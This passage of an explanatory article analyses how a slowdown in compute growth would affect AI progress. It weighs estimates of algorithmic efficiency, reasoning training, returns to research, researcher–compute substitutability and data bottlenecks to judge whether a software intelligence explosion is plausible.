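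A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.

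If compute for training and compute for experiments grow together, halving their growth also halves the growth of the time horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the equation and let their number keep growing, the same slowdown cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

To estimate dates, they use OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% reliability is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

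Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model against two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the amount of compute differs. Ten times more training compute went with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, with a slight flattening at the highest levels of compute. If that flattening is real, AI would reach week-long tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

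This check supports the link between training compute and the time horizon. It doesn't test the assumption that algorithms improve only through experiments, and that assumption makes the whole slowdown proportional. The delays are therefore better read as consequences of the second model than as evidence for it.

More recent data also fit the model less neatly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses METR's updated measurements, in which the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. If the time horizon always grew in proportion to compute, compute must have grown about 50% faster since 2023 than over the whole period. Compute for the largest training runs shows no such acceleration, although compute for experiments might have grown that fast.

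### Progress without larger training runs

The best evidence that AI can improve without ever-larger training runs comes from the last two years. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier in 2025. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with about 15 more points on this index. At that rate, compute growth of 4x a year would add about 9 points a year and efficiency growth of 3x a year would add about 7, for a total of 16, which is close to the actual trend. Halving the growth in compute would reduce the total to about 12 points a year in the first model and 8 in the second.

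If training compute hardly grew for a year and the index still rose by 14 or 15 points, efficiency would have to improve about ninefold, close to Anson Ho's best guess of 10x. Ho thinks better data explains such a period more easily than designs that need scale, since those designs would have little extra scale to use. The calculation uses a slope estimated by comparing many models at once, which probably overstates the effect of compute, so even more of the gain may have come from efficiency.

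However, a company can make its final training run smaller without using less compute overall. Epoch AI has estimated that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took most of the rest. GPT-5 could therefore have depended on growth in compute that isn't counted in its training total.

Much of the recent progress came from teaching models to reason at length. Developers do this mainly with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding task. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The extra reasoning lets the trained model try different approaches and catch mistakes.

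Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained about as much from this as they would have from 10 times more pretraining compute. The estimate comes from benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition problems). On the index, a tenfold gain corresponds to about 15 points, or one year of the trend. But these methods should help most on questions with checkable answers, so the average gain over all tasks is probably smaller.

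Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute relative to how much the model learns. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and makes 16 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long. Generating the attempts takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and training on them takes about 10¹⁷ more. This produces 16 right-or-wrong verdicts. In pretraining, the same compute would cover about 210,000 tokens of text, and the model could learn from its error in predicting each one.

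Long reasoning also increases the compute needed to run the finished model. An answer that takes 10,000 tokens needs about 20 times as much compute as one that takes 500. These methods move some of the demand for compute from pretraining to later stages, and companies need more chips to serve the same number of users.

Reinforcement learning compute could grow very quickly at first because it started small. If pretraining takes 10²⁶ FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 10²⁴, a developer can increase reinforcement learning compute 100-fold while only about doubling the total. The next tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of total compute, it can't grow much faster than the total.

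That is one reason to expect slower progress soon. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027. The arithmetic alone isn't enough to date a slowdown, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use after pretraining. Better methods could also get more out of each attempt.

The gains from reasoning training may depend on scale. Ho suggests that such training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, some progress that seems to need no extra pretraining was possible only because earlier pretraining runs had grown so large.

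### Could AI speed up its own research on fixed hardware?

Some researchers think that AI progress could accelerate even if the supply of chips stopped growing. More efficient software lets a company use the same chips to run more AI systems that do research. If those systems improve the software further, the company could run even more of them, and the cycle could repeat. People call this a software intelligence explosion.

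Whether it happens depends on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the amount it does each month is proportional to the efficiency of the software. If the first doubling of total research takes 12 months, later ones take this long:

| Returns to research, r | Second doubling (months) | Fifth doubling (months) | Tenth doubling (months) |
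|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 41.8 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Progress slows down when r is below 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of AI researchers. When r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in 2025 that r lies between 1 and 4. The other central estimates that Tadepalli collects run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. All but one of the published ranges include 1, so they don't establish whether progress would accelerate.

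Forecasters estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs such as staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled each year, which gives an r of 1. If efficiency instead grew 10x a year, as Ho guesses, r would be about 2.1.

But these calculations attribute efficiency gains to research alone, though the gains came partly from larger training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what would happen if algorithms improved half as fast with training compute held fixed. This would halve r, which Forethought concedes could very plausibly block an explosion. On Ho's faster estimate, halving r would bring it down to almost exactly 1.

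Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before he looked into scale dependence, though he doesn't rule it out. In principle, AI researchers could find many improvements that work at any scale, or designs that use existing compute far better. Ho suspects these are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them already. A clever enough AI might find ones that people have missed, but nobody can estimate the chance of that from past data.

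### Can researchers replace experiments?

A large number of AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments. If there were too few chips, the extra researchers would spend their time waiting. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

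Suppose researchers and compute matter equally at the start, and the number of researchers rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, research output rises about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 1, it rises 10-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it nearly doubles, and no number of researchers could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests they could substitute compute for employees.

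On this measure, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers and compute looked like good substitutes. But larger models may need larger experiments, so in a second version Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model a company could run. The elasticity was then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

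The second result is especially fragile because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most years and assumed that it was always one third of training compute. This assumption fixed the number of large experiments a company could run, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Both versions also rest on only 27 observations, so the study is weak evidence about what a compute slowdown would do.

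There are plausible ways round a shortage of experiments. Researchers can design them more carefully, choose better ones or learn to predict large runs from small ones. But a test by METR suggests that current AI agents soon run out of easy improvements. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found gains cheaply at first, then levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while people got steadier returns from extra money. (METR's curve for the agents comes from a single run.)

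### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much AI would have to help research for progress to accelerate without more compute or more people. They multiply three quantities:

returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency

Acceleration requires the product to be above 1. The first quantity is assumed to be 1 and the last 6.5, where one unit is about a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency. A model that scores one point higher on the index must then raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

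For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. They treat this as the gain since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit, and spread it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. This estimate is rough because the survey accompanied the report on Mythos Preview, which is neither of those models. They conclude that the feedback is still too weak, although it is getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and speeding up staff doesn't speed up research by as much if experiments remain slow.

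The comparison depends heavily on the returns to research. Keeping their other figures and changing only the rate of efficiency growth gives these thresholds:

| Past efficiency growth per year | Share that survives with fixed training compute | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Half | 0.5 | 31% |
| 3x | All | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10x | Half | 1.05 | 15% |
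| 10x | All | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a 9% gain would be enough. Research inputs may be growing faster than these figures assume, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does on them with a given number of chips. Both have to improve quickly. If AI gets more efficient but can't do certain tasks, the research is limited by how fast people do those tasks. If AI learns to do more tasks without getting more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work.

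The range of tasks seems to be growing fast enough, with an estimated return of 3.45, but efficiency is borderline, at 1.07. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within plausible ranges, progress accelerated in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't a 49% chance of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the published evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Progress accelerated in 85% of the simulations in the top fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the bottom fifth.

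The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments. If a shortage of either kind is a serious constraint, acceleration is less likely than in the simulations.

### A shortage of good data

Better data has been a large source of efficiency gains, and Forethought asks whether data could keep improving once AI surpassed human experts. Until then, developers can filter human writing or pay specialists to demonstrate their work. After that, AI would have to create better examples than any that exist, which takes more thought and more compute.

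New methods would also lack the millions of human-written explanations that help today's models understand the Transformer. An AI that matches people at current research might fall behind them again when working with its own inventions.

Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion but not stop it, and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. Its reasoning is that they slow every stage by about the same proportion. If every step takes 50% longer, the steps of 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months for an r of 1.2 become 18, 15.7 and 13.6 months, and each is still shorter than the last.

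That follows only if the handicap stays the same. If creating good data gets harder the further AI moves beyond human experts, r would fall, and even a small drop from 1.2 could change the conclusion. Forethought gives reasons to expect a steady handicap, such as the fact that checking an answer is easier than finding it, but no measurement. So far, reinforcement learning has worked best where answers are easy to check, which they aren't in much of AI research.

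In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is compatible with the study's, because an AI could do all the work of building its successor and still take as long as people do now.
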